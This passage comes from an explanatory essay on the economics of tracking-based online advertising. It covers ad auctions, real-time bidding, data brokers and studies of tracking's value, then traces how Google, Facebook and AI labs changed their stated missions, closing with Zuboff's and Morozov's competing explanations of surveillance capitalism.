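| Advertiser | Bid per click | Predicted click rate | Expected revenue per thousand views |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2.00 | 1% | $20 |
| B | $0.80 | 4% | $32 |

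B wins, although it bids less than half as much as A. In a second-price auction, the winner pays only what it needs to match the runner-up. B expects 40 clicks per thousand views, so it matches A's $20 by paying $0.50 a click. Google collects $20 per thousand views instead of $32, and B keeps the difference. With one slot for sale, B therefore has no reason to bid less than a click is worth to it.

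Bad predictions also lose Google money under this rule. If Google wrongly put B's click rate at 2 percent, the expected revenue from B's ad would fall to $16 and A would win. A would then pay $1.60 for each of its ten clicks, and Google would earn $16 per thousand views instead of the $20 an accurate prediction would have earned.

Google predicted the chance of a click from the search term and how often earlier searchers had clicked each advertisement, so it did not need to know much about individuals. But it now earned more from better predictions, and records of behaviour improved them. Shoshana Zuboff traces the start of surveillance capitalism to Google in these years. Battelle credits cost-per-click pricing with a revolution in marketing that shaped the search, social and mobile industries.

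### What a record of one person adds

A's click rate of 1 percent is an average across all viewers. Suppose A sells running shoes, and a third of the viewers have recently been looking at running shoes. Those viewers click 3 percent of the time, and the rest never click. Without behavioural records, A needs 3,000 views to get 30 clicks. If records identify the likely buyers, A gets the same 30 clicks from 1,000 views, and the remaining 2,000 can go to other advertisers.

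Among the likely buyers, A now beats B by $60 to $32 per thousand views, assuming that B's click rate is 4 percent in both groups. B still wins the other 2,000 views. If bids reflect what a click is worth, the 3,000 views were worth $96 to advertisers when B won them all, and are now worth $124 ($60 to A and $64 to B).

But the seller does not necessarily get any of that gain. Before the change, B paid $20 per thousand views, or $60 in all. Afterwards, A pays $32 for its thousand views, the amount it needs to match B. For the other 2,000, B only needs to match the next bidder. If a third advertiser, C, would pay $15 per thousand, B pays $30 and the seller earns $62 in total, slightly more than before. If C would pay only $10, the total falls to $52. In that case, better data reduces the seller's revenue even though it makes the advertisements more useful, because it splits one auction into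 two with fewer serious bidders in each.

*The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers* (Laub, Miller and Skiera, 2023) cites several mathematical models in which information about users can raise or lower prices for this reason. A platform with millions of advertisers will usually find another advertiser who bids well, but a small website might not.

### Beacon, the Like button and customer lists

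Facebook's members signed up under their own names and listed their friends, but Facebook, unlike DoubleClick, could not see what they did on other sites.

Beacon, launched in November 2007 with 44 partner sites, was Facebook's first large attempt to earn advertising revenue from records of what its members did online. When a member bought something from a partner, code on the partner's page reported the purchase to Facebook, which could announce it to the member's friends. Facebook treated the purchase as a recommendation and inferred little else from it. It hoped to make money by letting advertisers pay to attach messages to these announcements. One man's wife learned from Facebook that he had bought her a ring for Christmas. Zuckerberg apologised within a month, and Facebook closed Beacon in 2009 while settling a lawsuit over it.

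The Like button appeared on Facebook the same year and on other websites in 2010. Publishers added it eagerly because a click could bring them readers. The button loaded from Facebook's server, so a visitor's browser sent Facebook's cookie and the page's address to the company even if the visitor didn't click. Facebook could then connect the visit to a named account. For several years it did not use these visits to choose advertisements. In 2014 it announced that it would begin using people's activity on other sites and apps for this purpose, and in 2015 it extended this to pages with Like buttons.

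In 2013 the psychologist Michal Kosinski and two colleagues used about 58,000 volunteers' Facebook likes to predict traits that the volunteers had not necessarily disclosed. Given one gay man's likes and one straight man's, their model correctly identified which man was gay 88 percent of the time. Cambridge Analytica later made this kind of prediction notorious, but most advertisers want much simpler predictions, such as who is about to buy shoes.

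Beacon probably caused more anger because friends could see the result. The Like button sent records only to Facebook, where nobody else noticed them.

Facebook began accepting advertisers' customer lists in 2012. Before an upload, software turns each email address into a fixed string of characters, which is called hashing, and Facebook compares the strings with those for its members' addresses. Hashing hides the addresses, but Facebook can still identify the customers who are members, because it uses the matching strings to find their accounts. A year later Facebook added "lookalike" audiences. A shop could supply a list of its best thousand customers and pay to advertise to other members who Facebook found resembled them.

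Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* that Meta's new commercial terms give it the right to automatically copy pages from advertisers' websites. Product pages can help Meta match people to products, even though they are not records of people.

### Real-time bidding

DoubleClick's early network sold space on a limited group of sites. Towards the end of the 2000s, exchanges began to auction single views from thousands of sites to any company that connected to them. This is real-time bidding, and it usually takes about a tenth of a second:

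1. Ana, the runner from earlier, opens a news page. The site's software sends an exchange a bid request containing the page's address, her type of phone, her approximate location and an identifier for her browser or phone.
2. The exchange forwards the request to companies that bid for advertisers.
3. Each bidder looks up the identifier in its own records, predicts how likely Ana is to click or buy, and names a price.
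4. The exchange picks the winner, and the advertisement appears with the page.

Several companies between the advertiser and the news site take a share of what the advertiser pays. In 2016 staff at *The Guardian* bought advertisements in their own newspaper, and as little as 30 percent of the money reached the paper, according to the EFF. One test by one publisher does not give a reliable average, but it shows that tracking could raise what advertisers spend without raising a publisher's income by nearly as much.

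Losing bidders also receive the bid request, so a company could join an exchange just to collect the data. In December 2024, the FTC accused the data broker Mobilewalla of keeping information from bid requests, including people's locations, even when it had not won the auction. Real-time bidding blurs the distinction between selling access and selling records, because an exchange that sells only ad views must give bidders information about the viewers to do so.

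### The trade in records

Data brokers long predate the web. Acxiom, one of the largest, began in 1969. Brokers collect public records, retailers' sales records, product registrations and, more recently, location records from phone apps. They sort people into named groups that buyers can order. The nine brokers in the FTC's 2014 study sold categories such as "Expectant Parent" and "Diabetes Interest", and one of them had 3,000 pieces of information on nearly every American consumer. Besides marketers, banks pay brokers to check identities and detect fraud, and individuals pay to look one another up.

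Those nine brokers together earned about $426 million from these products in 2012. Facebook earned ten times as much from advertising that year, though there were other data brokers besides these nine.

In 2013 Facebook began letting advertisers choose audiences using information from data brokers such as Acxiom, including what kind of car a household was likely to buy. It announced the end of that arrangement in 2018, in the weeks after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, but advertisers could still upload lists of people that they had obtained elsewhere.

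In September 2024 the FTC's staff published *A Look Behind the Screens*, a detailed account of how social media and video companies collect data. The agency had ordered nine companies to describe their practices, including Facebook, YouTube, Snap, Reddit and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Staff found that the companies collected information about both users and non-users, and that some bought more from brokers. Many could keep this data indefinitely, and some did not delete all of a user's data on request. Staff called the companies' practices for limiting and retaining data "woefully inadequate". Most of the companies earned their money largely from advertising, which staff thought gave them a reason to collect as much data as possible.

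The FTC could compel companies to answer, so its staff saw material that outside researchers cannot get. But the answers mostly described 2019 and 2020, and they covered what companies collected, not how much revenue each kind of record produced. A company might keep huge amounts of data because storage is cheap and someone thinks the data could be useful later.

### How much tracking adds to the price of an advertisement

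Policymakers often assumed that tracking pays for free content. MediaPost, an advertising trade publication, noted that FTC staff had predicted some advertising-funded content would disappear if the rules opted people out of online advertisements by default.

The first study to cast serious doubt on this was *Online Tracking and Publishers’ Revenues* (Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti, 2019). It compared views with and without a cookie for millions of advertisements on the sites of one large American media company during a week in May 2016. A cookie added only $0.00008 in revenue per advertisement, or eight cents per thousand views, according to the abstract as quoted in LarrysWorld's *Behavioral ads aren’t much more profitable for publishers*.

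Google published a very different result the same year. It turned off third-party cookies for a random share of the traffic on 500 of its largest publishers' sites. PPC Land, another trade publication, reported that revenue from that traffic was 52 percent lower on average, and 62 percent lower for news publishers. Johnson and Neumann (2024) summarise such research as showing that a cookie roughly doubles the price of an advertisement, but Google's test is one of the two studies they cite.

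Newer estimates mostly fall between these extremes. Laub and colleagues studied 42 million views on European websites in 2016 and 218 million in mobile apps in 2023. Google (2024) repeated its test with the Privacy Sandbox switched on, a set of browser tools that it hoped would replace cookies. The latest large study, which appeared in the journal *PNAS*, covers 200 million views worldwide, according to Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?*

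| Study | What it covered | Fall in price or revenue without tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Marotta and colleagues | One US publisher's sites, 2016 | 4% or 8%, depending on who cites it |
| Google, 2019 | 500 large publishers worldwide | 52% |
| Laub and colleagues, first study | 111 European websites, 2016 | 18% |
| Laub and colleagues, second study | 10,526 apps, 2023 | 23% |
| Google, 2024 | Publishers using its Ad Manager and AdSense services, with Privacy Sandbox | 20% and 18% |
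| Boston University | Views worldwide | About 35% |

According to Google, its 2024 figures would have been worse without the Sandbox, which recovered 13 percentage points of revenue for Ad Manager publishers and 3 for AdSense publishers. That implies losses without it of about a third for Ad Manager publishers and a fifth for AdSense publishers. The Ad Manager loss is close to the *PNAS* estimate, but the *PNAS* researchers also found that the Sandbox recovered only a small part of the lost revenue. Google has since abandoned its plan to remove third-party cookies from its Chrome browser.

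The results differ partly because the studies looked at different publishers. Laub and colleagues compare the company in the Marotta study to Condé Nast, which runs sites about fashion and other specific subjects. An advertiser can guess what a reader of a fashion site might buy without knowing anything else about her. Advertisers can infer less from a general news page, which may be why news publishers lost so much in Google's test. In their own data, Laub and colleagues found that general news sites and sites with unedited content lost more than specialist and high-quality ones. They also found that small publishers lost less than large ones, contrary to the advertising industry's fears.

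The methods also differ. Marotta and colleagues compared people who had cookies with people who did not, and who may have differed in other ways, such as being more technically skilled. Researchers can adjust for known differences, but random assignment, which Google used, also deals with unknown ones. Google has an obvious interest in a high figure, but its report cited earlier observational studies with similar results, including one that found 52 percent less revenue from people who had opted out of behavioural advertising.

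Neither method measures what would happen if tracking stopped everywhere. In Google's test, an advertiser that could not recognise one reader could spend its money on another who still had a cookie. If nobody had cookies, advertisers could not make that switch on the open web, and some of the money would probably return to the publishers who lost it. The comparisons by Marotta's and Laub's teams have the same limitation. Several publishers told Digiday that people had misapplied Google's figure, though one executive at a large publisher thought the underlying warning was right. Estimating the effect of a complete ban requires a model of how advertisers would respond. *Economic Consequences of Online Tracking Restrictions* (2023) cites one such model from 2013, which predicted that publishers' revenue would fall by 38.5 percent. Estimates of the loss in the same review range from 6 to 65 percent.

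On the evidence so far, tracking raises the advertising prices most publishers receive, probably by more than the Marotta study suggested, but this doesn't mean every extra record is worth something. Laub and colleagues compared different kinds of data and found that most of the value came from the identifier, which lets a company recognise the same browser or phone again. An identifier is enough to count how often somebody has seen an advertisement and check whether they bought anything afterwards. Browsing history, which most people find more intrusive, added little for most publishers. This weakens both the industry's case for collecting everything and some critics' assumption that the most intimate information earns the most money.

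### Apple's prompt

In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and most people refused. In the 2023 data that Laub and colleagues used, advertisers could track 17 percent of Apple users, compared with 91 percent of Android users.

These figures show little sign that advertisers began paying more for untrackable users as their numbers grew. The price difference between trackable and untrackable users was 23 percent in 2023, slightly larger than the 18 percent in 2016, when 85 percent of users were trackable. But the comparison is rough, because the 2016 figure comes from websites and the 2023 figure from apps.

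The prompt also hurt Meta, which had relied on other companies' apps to report what people did after seeing an advertisement. In February 2022 its finance chief estimated that Apple's change would cost Meta about $10 billion that year. Meta's advertising revenue fell by roughly 1 percent in 2022, to $113.6 billion. This was its first annual decline, and a strong dollar and competition from TikTok also contributed. Meta made the $10 billion estimate while publicly fighting Apple. If the estimate was right, losing these records cost Meta about 8 percent of the advertising revenue it would otherwise have had. That is much less than 52 percent, though Meta lost only some of its records on some phones.

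Meta recovered quickly. It still had data on what people did on Facebook and Instagram, and it invested heavily in predicting what they did elsewhere. By 2025 its advertising revenue was 73 percent higher than in 2022. But it still lists its dependence on "data signals" it does not control as a risk to its results.

Platforms that collect their own records may even gain when tracking across sites becomes harder. *Economic Consequences of Online Tracking Restrictions* cites a 2020 estimate that ending all online tracking would move between $32 billion and $39 billion a year from the open web to companies such as Meta, Google and Apple. The data a platform collects on its own service can be worth far more than a cookie. The paper also cites a study of a Chinese shopping platform on which the loss of tracking cut product views by 33 percent and the value of sales by 81 percent.

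### What Meta and Google earn from advertising

The latest accounts run to the end of September 2026. The table combines figures from Meta, Alphabet, *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (EconoTimes, 2026) and *YouTube ad revenue grows, but slows, during Alphabet's Q3* (Keys, 2026). The totals given for Google are those of Alphabet, its parent company.

| Company and period | Advertising revenue | Total revenue | Advertising's share |
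|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024 | $160.6bn | $164.5bn | 97.6% |
| Meta, 2025 | $196.2bn | $201.0bn | 97.6% |
| Meta, third quarter of 2026 | $63.1bn | $64.6bn | 97.6% |
| Google, 2023 | $237.9bn | $307.4bn | 77.4% |
| Google, 2024 | $264.6bn | $350.0bn | 75.6% |
| Google, 2025 | $294.7bn | $402.8bn | 73.2% |
| Google, third quarter of 2026 | $82.0bn | $127.6bn | 64.3% |

Advertising's share of Google's revenue fell because the company's cloud computing business grew. Advertising revenue was still 10.6 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier.

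Google and Meta both report advertising volume and price separately. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that people clicked on 8 percent more advertisements on Google's search engine and other services than a year earlier, and that advertisers paid 4 percent more per click. Together, those increases account for the 12 percent growth in search revenue. Meta showed 10 percent more advertisements at an average price 14 percent higher. Its volume grew faster than its price in 2025, but price is now growing faster. Better predictions would raise prices, as would more advertisers bidding for the same slots, and the companies' accounts do not separate the two effects.

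The research on cookies applies to only a small part of Google's advertising revenue. Google separately reports revenue from advertising on other companies' sites and apps as Google Network, which PPC Land (2026) describes as its AdSense, AdMob and Ad Manager services. In the third quarter, Network revenue was $7.5 billion, 9 percent of Google's advertising total, while search, which depends much less on tracking, brought in more than eight times as much. Annual Network revenue fell from $31.3 billion in 2023 to $29.8 billion in 2025. Alphabet still warns investors that technologies limiting its ability to personalise advertisements could harm its business.

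## How technology companies changed their account of themselves

In 1998, a few months before they started the company, Google's founders were warning about advertising itself.

### Google from 1998 to 2005

Sergey Brin and Larry Page were doctoral students at Stanford when they described their search engine in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998). In an appendix, they predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

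One of Brin and Page's examples concerned pressure from advertisers. When someone searched their prototype for "cellular phone", a top result was a study of how phones distract drivers. A search engine that sold phone advertisements would have trouble justifying that result to the companies buying them. Another example showed how a search engine could benefit from poor results even without such pressure. They noticed that a major search engine did not return a large airline's homepage when people searched for the airline by name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement linked to its name, which a better search engine would have made unnecessary. They reasoned that the better the results are, the fewer advertisements people need to find what they want.

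Google's founders accepted that companies with something new to sell would always pay to advertise, but they thought it crucial to have a competitive search engine that was "transparent and in the academic realm". They did not yet need advertisers, because the National Science Foundation and other public agencies supported their research, and IBM, Intel and Sun had donated equipment. Google's revenue in 1999 was only $220,000, according to socalTECH's *Google Files $2.7B IPO, Exposes Applied Semantics Financials* (2004).

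Google reported revenue of $3.189 billion for 2004, the year it first sold shares to the public. Advertisers paid 99 percent of it, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google 10-K*. In Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*, Page told future shareholders that the company wanted to improve the lives of as many people as possible and that its principle was "Don't be evil". He called its advertisements "relevant and useful rather than intrusive and annoying". Google took no payment for its search results, and Page compared it to a well-run newspaper, which labels its advertisements and does not let advertisers influence its articles.

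The comparison addresses the phone example but not the airline one. Google can refuse to sell places in its results and still earn more when those results leave people a reason to click on an advertisement. Brin and Page had hoped that competition would help, but in 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in search. He found that Google had concluded from a 2020 study that it would not lose search revenue if it made its results significantly worse. The study does not show that Google did make them worse.

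Page mentioned privacy once. He wrote that some people had concerns, mainly about the targeted advertisements in Gmail, and that this "could lead to negative perceptions about Google". Google's software scanned people's emails to choose those advertisements until 2017. Page believed that Gmail protected its users' privacy but did not explain how.

A year later, Google's *2005 Founders' Letter* called "Don't be evil" the company's "moral compass" and described web search and advertising together as "our main products". In 1998, Brin and Page had seen advertising as a threat to search.

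### Facebook from 2012 to 2017

In *Facebook IPO*, a letter to investors, Zuckerberg (2012) wrote that Facebook "was not originally created to be a company" and that its mission was "to make the world more open and connected". He compared Facebook to the printing press and television, and expected more sharing to lead to stronger relationships, better products and more accountable governments. He wrote that Facebook made money to build better services, not the other way round. The letter uses the word "advertising" once, in a list of things he had built.

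The letter formed part of Facebook's prospectus, the *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2012). Facebook had revenue of $3.7 billion in 2011, with 85 percent from advertising and much of the rest from fees on virtual goods in games. In the letter, Zuckerberg wrote of a network of relationships built from the bottom up. Elsewhere, the prospectus described the "social context" Facebook offered advertisers, such as the news that a friend had liked a product. It also listed a fall in the time people spent on Facebook among the risks to advertising revenue.

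Zuckerberg's letter is best read as a notice to investors that he intended to put the mission ahead of short-term profit. The prospectus warned that he controlled a majority of the votes and could act on that intention. He was hardly hiding the business from investors, since they received both accounts in the same filing.

Andrew Bosworth, who ran Facebook's advertising products, took the mission to an extreme in a June 2016 internal memo called "The Ugly". BuzzFeed News obtained it two years later, and The Next Web's *Top Facebook exec defended data collection in leaked 2016 memo* (2018) includes the full text. Bosworth wrote that connecting people might save someone from suicide, or might lead to a death through bullying or a terrorist attack. He said Facebook would connect them anyway, because it believed that connecting "more people more often" was good in itself. He thought this justified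 all its work on growth, including "questionable contact importing practices", which used people's address books to find new members.

Bosworth laughed off the idea that Facebook connected people for the sake of its share price. But he also made the commercial argument that the products everyone uses win, rather than the best ones. He did not mention advertising, though Facebook (2017) reported $26.9 billion in advertising revenue for 2016.

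After the memo leaked, Bosworth said he had never agreed with it and had written it to start a debate. Zuckerberg said that he and most people at Facebook had strongly disagreed with it. A former employee told BuzzFeed that it was one of Bosworth's least popular posts. The memo is therefore weak evidence of what the staff believed. Its account of the company's growth tactics is more reliable, because Bosworth was writing for colleagues who would have known if he had made them up.

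In June 2017 Facebook adopted a new mission, to "give people the power to build community and bring the world closer together". *Our First Communities Summit and New Tools For Group Admins* (Jin, 2017) announced accompanying features, including statistics for people who ran Facebook groups. The Irish Times quoted Zuckerberg's complaint that connecting people "was not supposed to be controversial". In a CNN interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Facebook Has a New Mission*, he stated almost word for word the networked utopianism he had just given up: Facebook used to think that giving people a voice and connecting them would "make a lot of the things in the world better by themselves".

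The new mission had some effect on the product. In its results for the fourth quarter of 2017, Facebook said it had reduced the time people spent on the service by roughly 50 million hours a day, or about two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users, partly by showing fewer viral videos. Facebook was willing to give up some engagement at a time when doing so cost it little. Its advertising revenue that quarter was still 48 percent higher than a year earlier, mostly because advertisers paid higher prices.

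### Cambridge Analytica

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, paid people to take a personality quiz through a Facebook app. About 270,000 people installed it. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect information about their users' friends, so Kogan obtained data on many more people. Bronner, in *Read the Controversial 2016 Facebook Memo*, gives the early press figure of 50 million. Facebook later put the number at up to 87 million, or more than 300 for each person who installed the app.

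Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. This broke Facebook's rules. Facebook found out from a newspaper report in December 2015 and accepted assurances that the data was gone. In March 2018 a former employee of the consultancy, Christopher Wylie, told the story to *The Observer* and *The New York Times*. Cambridge Analytica closed within two months, and Facebook paid for the affair over several years:

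- The UK's data protection regulator fined it £500,000, the legal maximum for the period.
- The FTC fined it $5 billion in 2019 for breaking an earlier privacy order.
- The US financial regulator fined it $100 million for describing the misuse of data to investors as a mere possibility when it knew that misuse had occurred.
- It agreed in 2022 to pay users $725 million to settle their lawsuit.

The FTC's fine against Facebook was a record for a privacy case, but it was less than five weeks of the company's 2018 revenue. Nobody has shown that Cambridge Analytica's predictions changed an election. The UK regulator concluded in 2020 that Cambridge Analytica had mostly used well-known methods.

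Kogan got the data through Facebook's developer platform, not by advertising or by buying it from Facebook. Facebook gave developers access for free because it wanted them to build apps, and Zuckerberg had praised the platform in his 2012 letter for making products more social. Facebook's advertising business, by contrast, had every reason to keep the data to itself. The ideal of an open and connected world was therefore at least as much to blame as the advertising business, though people often treat the affair as the typical scandal of targeted advertising.

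### The promise of a private network

A year after the scandal, Zuckerberg announced in *A Privacy-Focused Vision for Social Networking* that Facebook would move from a digital town square towards a digital living room. The six principles he set out include keeping messages for less time and encrypting them so that not even Facebook could read them.

In *Zuckerberg essay on Facebook's future omitted clarity about ad-driven data collection*, Swift (2019) counted two uses of the word "advertising" in Zuckerberg's 3,166-word essay. Zuckerberg wrote about who else could see people's messages but not about Facebook's tracking of what people did on other sites and apps. A year earlier he had told Congress, "We sell ads, Senator." Investors seem to have assumed that Facebook would keep doing so, as its share price rose slightly on the day the essay was published.

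Facebook kept part of the promise by making encryption the default in Messenger in 2023 and offering it as an option on Instagram. But Meta removed the Instagram option on 8 May 2026, which gave it access to the content of messages there, according to Help Net Security's *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back* (2026). Meta said it did so because very few people had turned the option on. Sifaoui (2026), in *Built to fail*, objects that low use was to be expected because the feature was off by default and available only in some regions. This is a good objection, but it doesn't show why Meta removed the option. Police forces and child-protection groups had also been pressing Meta not to encrypt messages.

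| Text | Stated purpose | Stated view of advertising | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brin and Page's paper, 1998 | Better search results and a tool for researchers | It biases search engines | None; grants and donated equipment |
| Google founders' letter, 2004 | Improving as many lives as possible | Useful if relevant and labelled | $3.2bn, 99% from advertising |
| Zuckerberg's letter, 2012 | A more open and connected world | One passing mention | $3.7bn in 2011, 85% from advertising |
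| Bosworth's memo, 2016 | Connecting people | None | $27.6bn, 97% from advertising |
| Facebook's mission, 2017 | Bringing the world closer together | None | $40.7bn, 98% from advertising |
| Zuckerberg's essay, 2019 | Private communication | Two mentions | $70.7bn, 99% from advertising |

Facebook changed its stated purpose twice in three years, while advertisers continued to provide nearly all its revenue. The statements in the table don't mention advertisers, but the omission is less suspicious than it looks because Goldman and other executives defended advertising at length elsewhere.

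### Staff protests from 2017 to 2019

Employees sometimes held their companies to these statements. In January 2017 about 2,000 Google workers protested against President Trump's ban on travellers from several mainly Muslim countries, and Brin joined them. The next protests were against Google itself. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter that cited "Don't be evil" and objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. About 1,400 employees then objected to a censored search engine for China, which Google later abandoned. In November 2018 some 20,000 walked out over the company's generous treatment of executives accused of sexual harassment.

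A mission statement could therefore lose a company business, at least while engineers were hard to replace. Weber remembers that companies eager for talent gave in to a growing list of political demands. But the protesters rarely challenged the advertising business that paid their salaries. They came closest in October 2019, when more than 250 Facebook employees objected to the company's decision to let politicians run advertisements without fact-checking. They also asked it to limit the targeting of political advertisements. Facebook refused both requests.

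Some of the gains did not last. In late 2019 Google dismissed several workers who had been active in the protests, saying they had broken its data security rules. In February 2025 the company dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance.

### Techno-optimism and military work

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Netscape and became one of the Valley's most powerful investors, published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. In it he says that electric light solved the problem of darkness, vaccines solved pandemics, and the internet solved isolation. He thus treats connecting people, once the industry's whole purpose, as one of several problems already solved. According to Weber, Andreessen believes that free markets and technology will solve every problem if people work hard and reject "The Enemy", a group of ideas that includes "tech ethics" and "trust and safety"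 (the industry's name for protecting users from abuse).

Other executives began to speak of national strength. *Silicon Valley Goes To War* (Fang, 2026) describes an industry that once played down its military contracts and now advertises them. In August 2024 the start-up investor Y Combinator funded its first weapons company, which planned to build cheap anti-ship missiles. Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, argues in a book that the Valley "lost its way" when its best engineers built delivery apps instead of helping to defend the country. In June 2025 the US Army Reserve made Bosworth, by then Meta's chief technology officer, a lieutenant colonel.

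Venture capital investment in American defence start-ups grew more than tenfold between 2019 and 2024, to about $3 billion, according to the data Fang cites. Meta's advertising revenue in 2024 was more than fifty times that amount. Patriotic language fairly describes the business of Palantir, which has had government customers from its early years, but Meta still relies on advertisers for its revenue despite adopting such language.

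### AI laboratories and the benefit of humanity

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that hoped to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors paid for its research. In its charter of April 2018, it promised to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, "benefits all of humanity". It also promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building such a system first, it would stop competing with that project and help it.

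OpenAI has since shortened its stated mission. In its tax filing for 2023, the non-profit described AI that "safely benefits humanity" without the need for a financial return. The filing for 2024 kept the benefit to all of humanity but left out "safely" and the phrase about money. By the time that filing drew attention in early 2026, OpenAI had a commercial arm that sold subscriptions and software, and it was starting to sell advertisements.

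Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, and Google DeepMind also say that they work for the benefit of humanity. This claim is harder to check than Facebook's old one, because nobody can count the benefits to humanity of a technology still under development, and almost any source of revenue is compatible with the goal. Facebook could count the people it had connected, and critics could then ask whether those people were better off. OpenAI's promise to help a competitor is easier to test, because outsiders could see whether the company kept it.

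Anthropic's dispute with the US government in 2026 provides better evidence than a mission statement, because the company's position was expensive. Anthropic would not let the government use its Claude models for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. On 27 February, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026), President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a threat to the national security supply chain and banned it, along with contractors that used its products, from government contracts. Dispatches accuses OpenAI of stepping in to do what Anthropic had refused to do, though OpenAI said that its own agreement with the Pentagon ruled out mass domestic surveillance. The refusal shows that Anthropic would lose money over surveillance by the state, but it doesn't test how an AI company treats personal data when advertisers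 want it.

### Whose beliefs changed

Turner had some informal evidence of what employees believed, which mission statements cannot establish. He told Sun that he spent time around the Google News team in 2006 and 2007 and asked them what they meant by good. They said that giving people information was good, and that Google did this. When he suggested that what was good for Google must then be good for the world, they agreed. Others told him that if a product were so bad, people wouldn't use it. Turner thought money came to look like proof that the company was doing right.

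Turner recalled these conversations almost twenty years later and probably condensed several into one. But they suggest another reason, besides Goldman's point about keeping the product free, why staff saw no conflict between the mission and the advertising. If revenue is a sign that a company is serving people, then any way of earning it fits a mission to serve the world.

Weber still defends the old idealism. He concedes that much of it was empty talk and that the internet giants have arguably done at least as much harm as good, but he thinks this is no reason to make self-interest the industry's only principle. His example of someone who got rich while doing good is Craig Newmark of Craigslist, the classified-advertising site. Craigslist charges for some listings and has little need to know who reads them, so Newmark could make his fortune without tracking people. But he still owns most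 of the company and has not had to satisfy the kind of shareholders that Google and Facebook took on.

By 2026 many critics were describing Silicon Valley as an industry that had been corrupted. Noah (2026), in *How the Tech World Turned Evil*, describes counterculture idealists who became greedy monopolists. Peter Thiel, one of Noah's main subjects, does not fit this account well, because he helped found a conservative student newspaper at Stanford in 1987. In *Governing Without Accountability* (2026), an interview on the podcast Straight White American Jesus, Stanford professor Adrian Daub rejects the idea of a broad political transformation. He argues that a small class of billionaires, including Andreessen, Thiel and Elon Musk, moved to the right in a backlash against the MeToo and Black Lives Matter movements and the social pressures that followed the pandemic. Political donations support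 his main point, since employees of the largest technology companies still gave mostly to Democrats in 2024.

A small group that holds most of the votes can change what a company stands for. When Google went public, its executives and directors kept 61.4 percent of the voting power, and Page defended this as a way to protect the company's values from impatient investors. Zuckerberg has similar control at Meta. In one week of January 2025, he ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and most of its diversity programmes.

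## Why the shift happened: the competing explanations

Zuckerberg's voting control of Meta let him change its policies within a week, but it doesn't explain why Google, Facebook and many smaller companies all came to make money from records of people's behaviour. Critics and historians have variously blamed Google's investors, the counterculture, monopoly, the Clinton administration and the Pentagon. These explanations are more compatible than their supporters suggest, because the business may have started for one reason and grown for another.

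### Zuboff and behavioural surplus

Shoshana Zuboff, a retired Harvard Business School professor, traces the shift to Google in the years after the dot-com crash. Workers' Liberty's *Capital rules exploitation not nudging* (2019), a review of her work, describes Google as having no clear business plan in 1998 and learning to use records of behaviour to sell advertising only after the crash. Two venture capital firms had invested $25 million in Google in 1999. In Zuboff's account, they lost patience as other start-ups collapsed, and to save the company, the founders gave up their objections to advertising.

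Google already had an enormous log of searches. Suppose Ana searches for running shoes, ignores the top two results and clicks the third. If thousands of people do the same, Google can move that result up, and Ana gets a better search engine in return for her data. Zuboff has no complaint about this exchange. Her theory concerns the data left over, and it uses three terms:

- *Behavioural surplus* is the part of the record that the company does not need to provide or improve the service.
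- *Prediction products* are forecasts that software makes from the surplus, such as the chance that Ana will click on an advertisement.
- *Behavioural futures markets* are the markets in which advertisers and other businesses buy those forecasts.

Surveillance capitalism is the economy built on this trade. By Zuboff's definition, it claims "human experience as free raw material for translation into behavioral data" (quoted in Lipartito 2021, *Surveillance Capitalism*). Zuboff therefore rejects the saying that people who pay nothing are the product. She calls them the source of the raw material and says the real customers are the businesses that buy predictions (quoted in The New Atlantis).

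She thinks competition then drives companies to collect more records, and later more kinds of records. In her account, they finally look for ways to steer people's behavior, because they can predict it most reliably when they cause it.

Her best documentary evidence is a 2003 patent application titled "Generating User Information for Use in Targeted Advertising". According to The Nation's *At the Frontiers of Surveillance Capitalism*, Google had until then linked advertisements only to search queries and used the rest of its logs, including people's locations and how long they stayed on a page, to improve the service. The application described how to use such information to choose advertisements.

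A patent shows what Google's engineers thought possible, but the company only began showing people advertisements based on their browsing interests in March 2009. By then it had been earning billions for years from search advertisements, which it chose mainly by search term and past clicks. Zuboff could answer that those clicks were behavioural surplus too, since they came from users and served advertisers. That would make the dates fit, but it would also make the idea much less alarming, because a count of clicks on an advertisement reveals very little about anybody's life. DoubleClick was already using browsing records to choose advertisements before Google sold any advertising. The crash therefore explains Google's turn to advertising better than it explains why the industry began to track people.

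### Morozov's reply that this is ordinary capitalism

Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, thinks that Zuboff has mistaken a familiar system for a new one. In *Capitalism's new clothes*, published in *The Baffler*, Morozov (2019) separates two claims that she combines. The first is a modest description of how Google and Facebook fight over data at their users' expense, and the second is that surveillance capitalism has become the dominant form of capitalism, with its own laws that override the old ones. He finds plenty of evidence for the first but almost none for the second. Where she lacks evidence, he says, Zuboff relies on the circular argument that surveillance capitalists collect data because surveillance capitalism requires it.

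He offers a simpler theory. Technology companies, like all companies, need to secure long-term profits. They grow faster than their competitors, push costs onto other people and use political influence, and they collect data where it helps. He tests this on companies that fit Zuboff's scheme badly:

- Uber collected data on its riders and drivers, but it did not depend on advertising and lost billions of dollars a year. Investors paid for those losses because they hoped it would beat its rivals.
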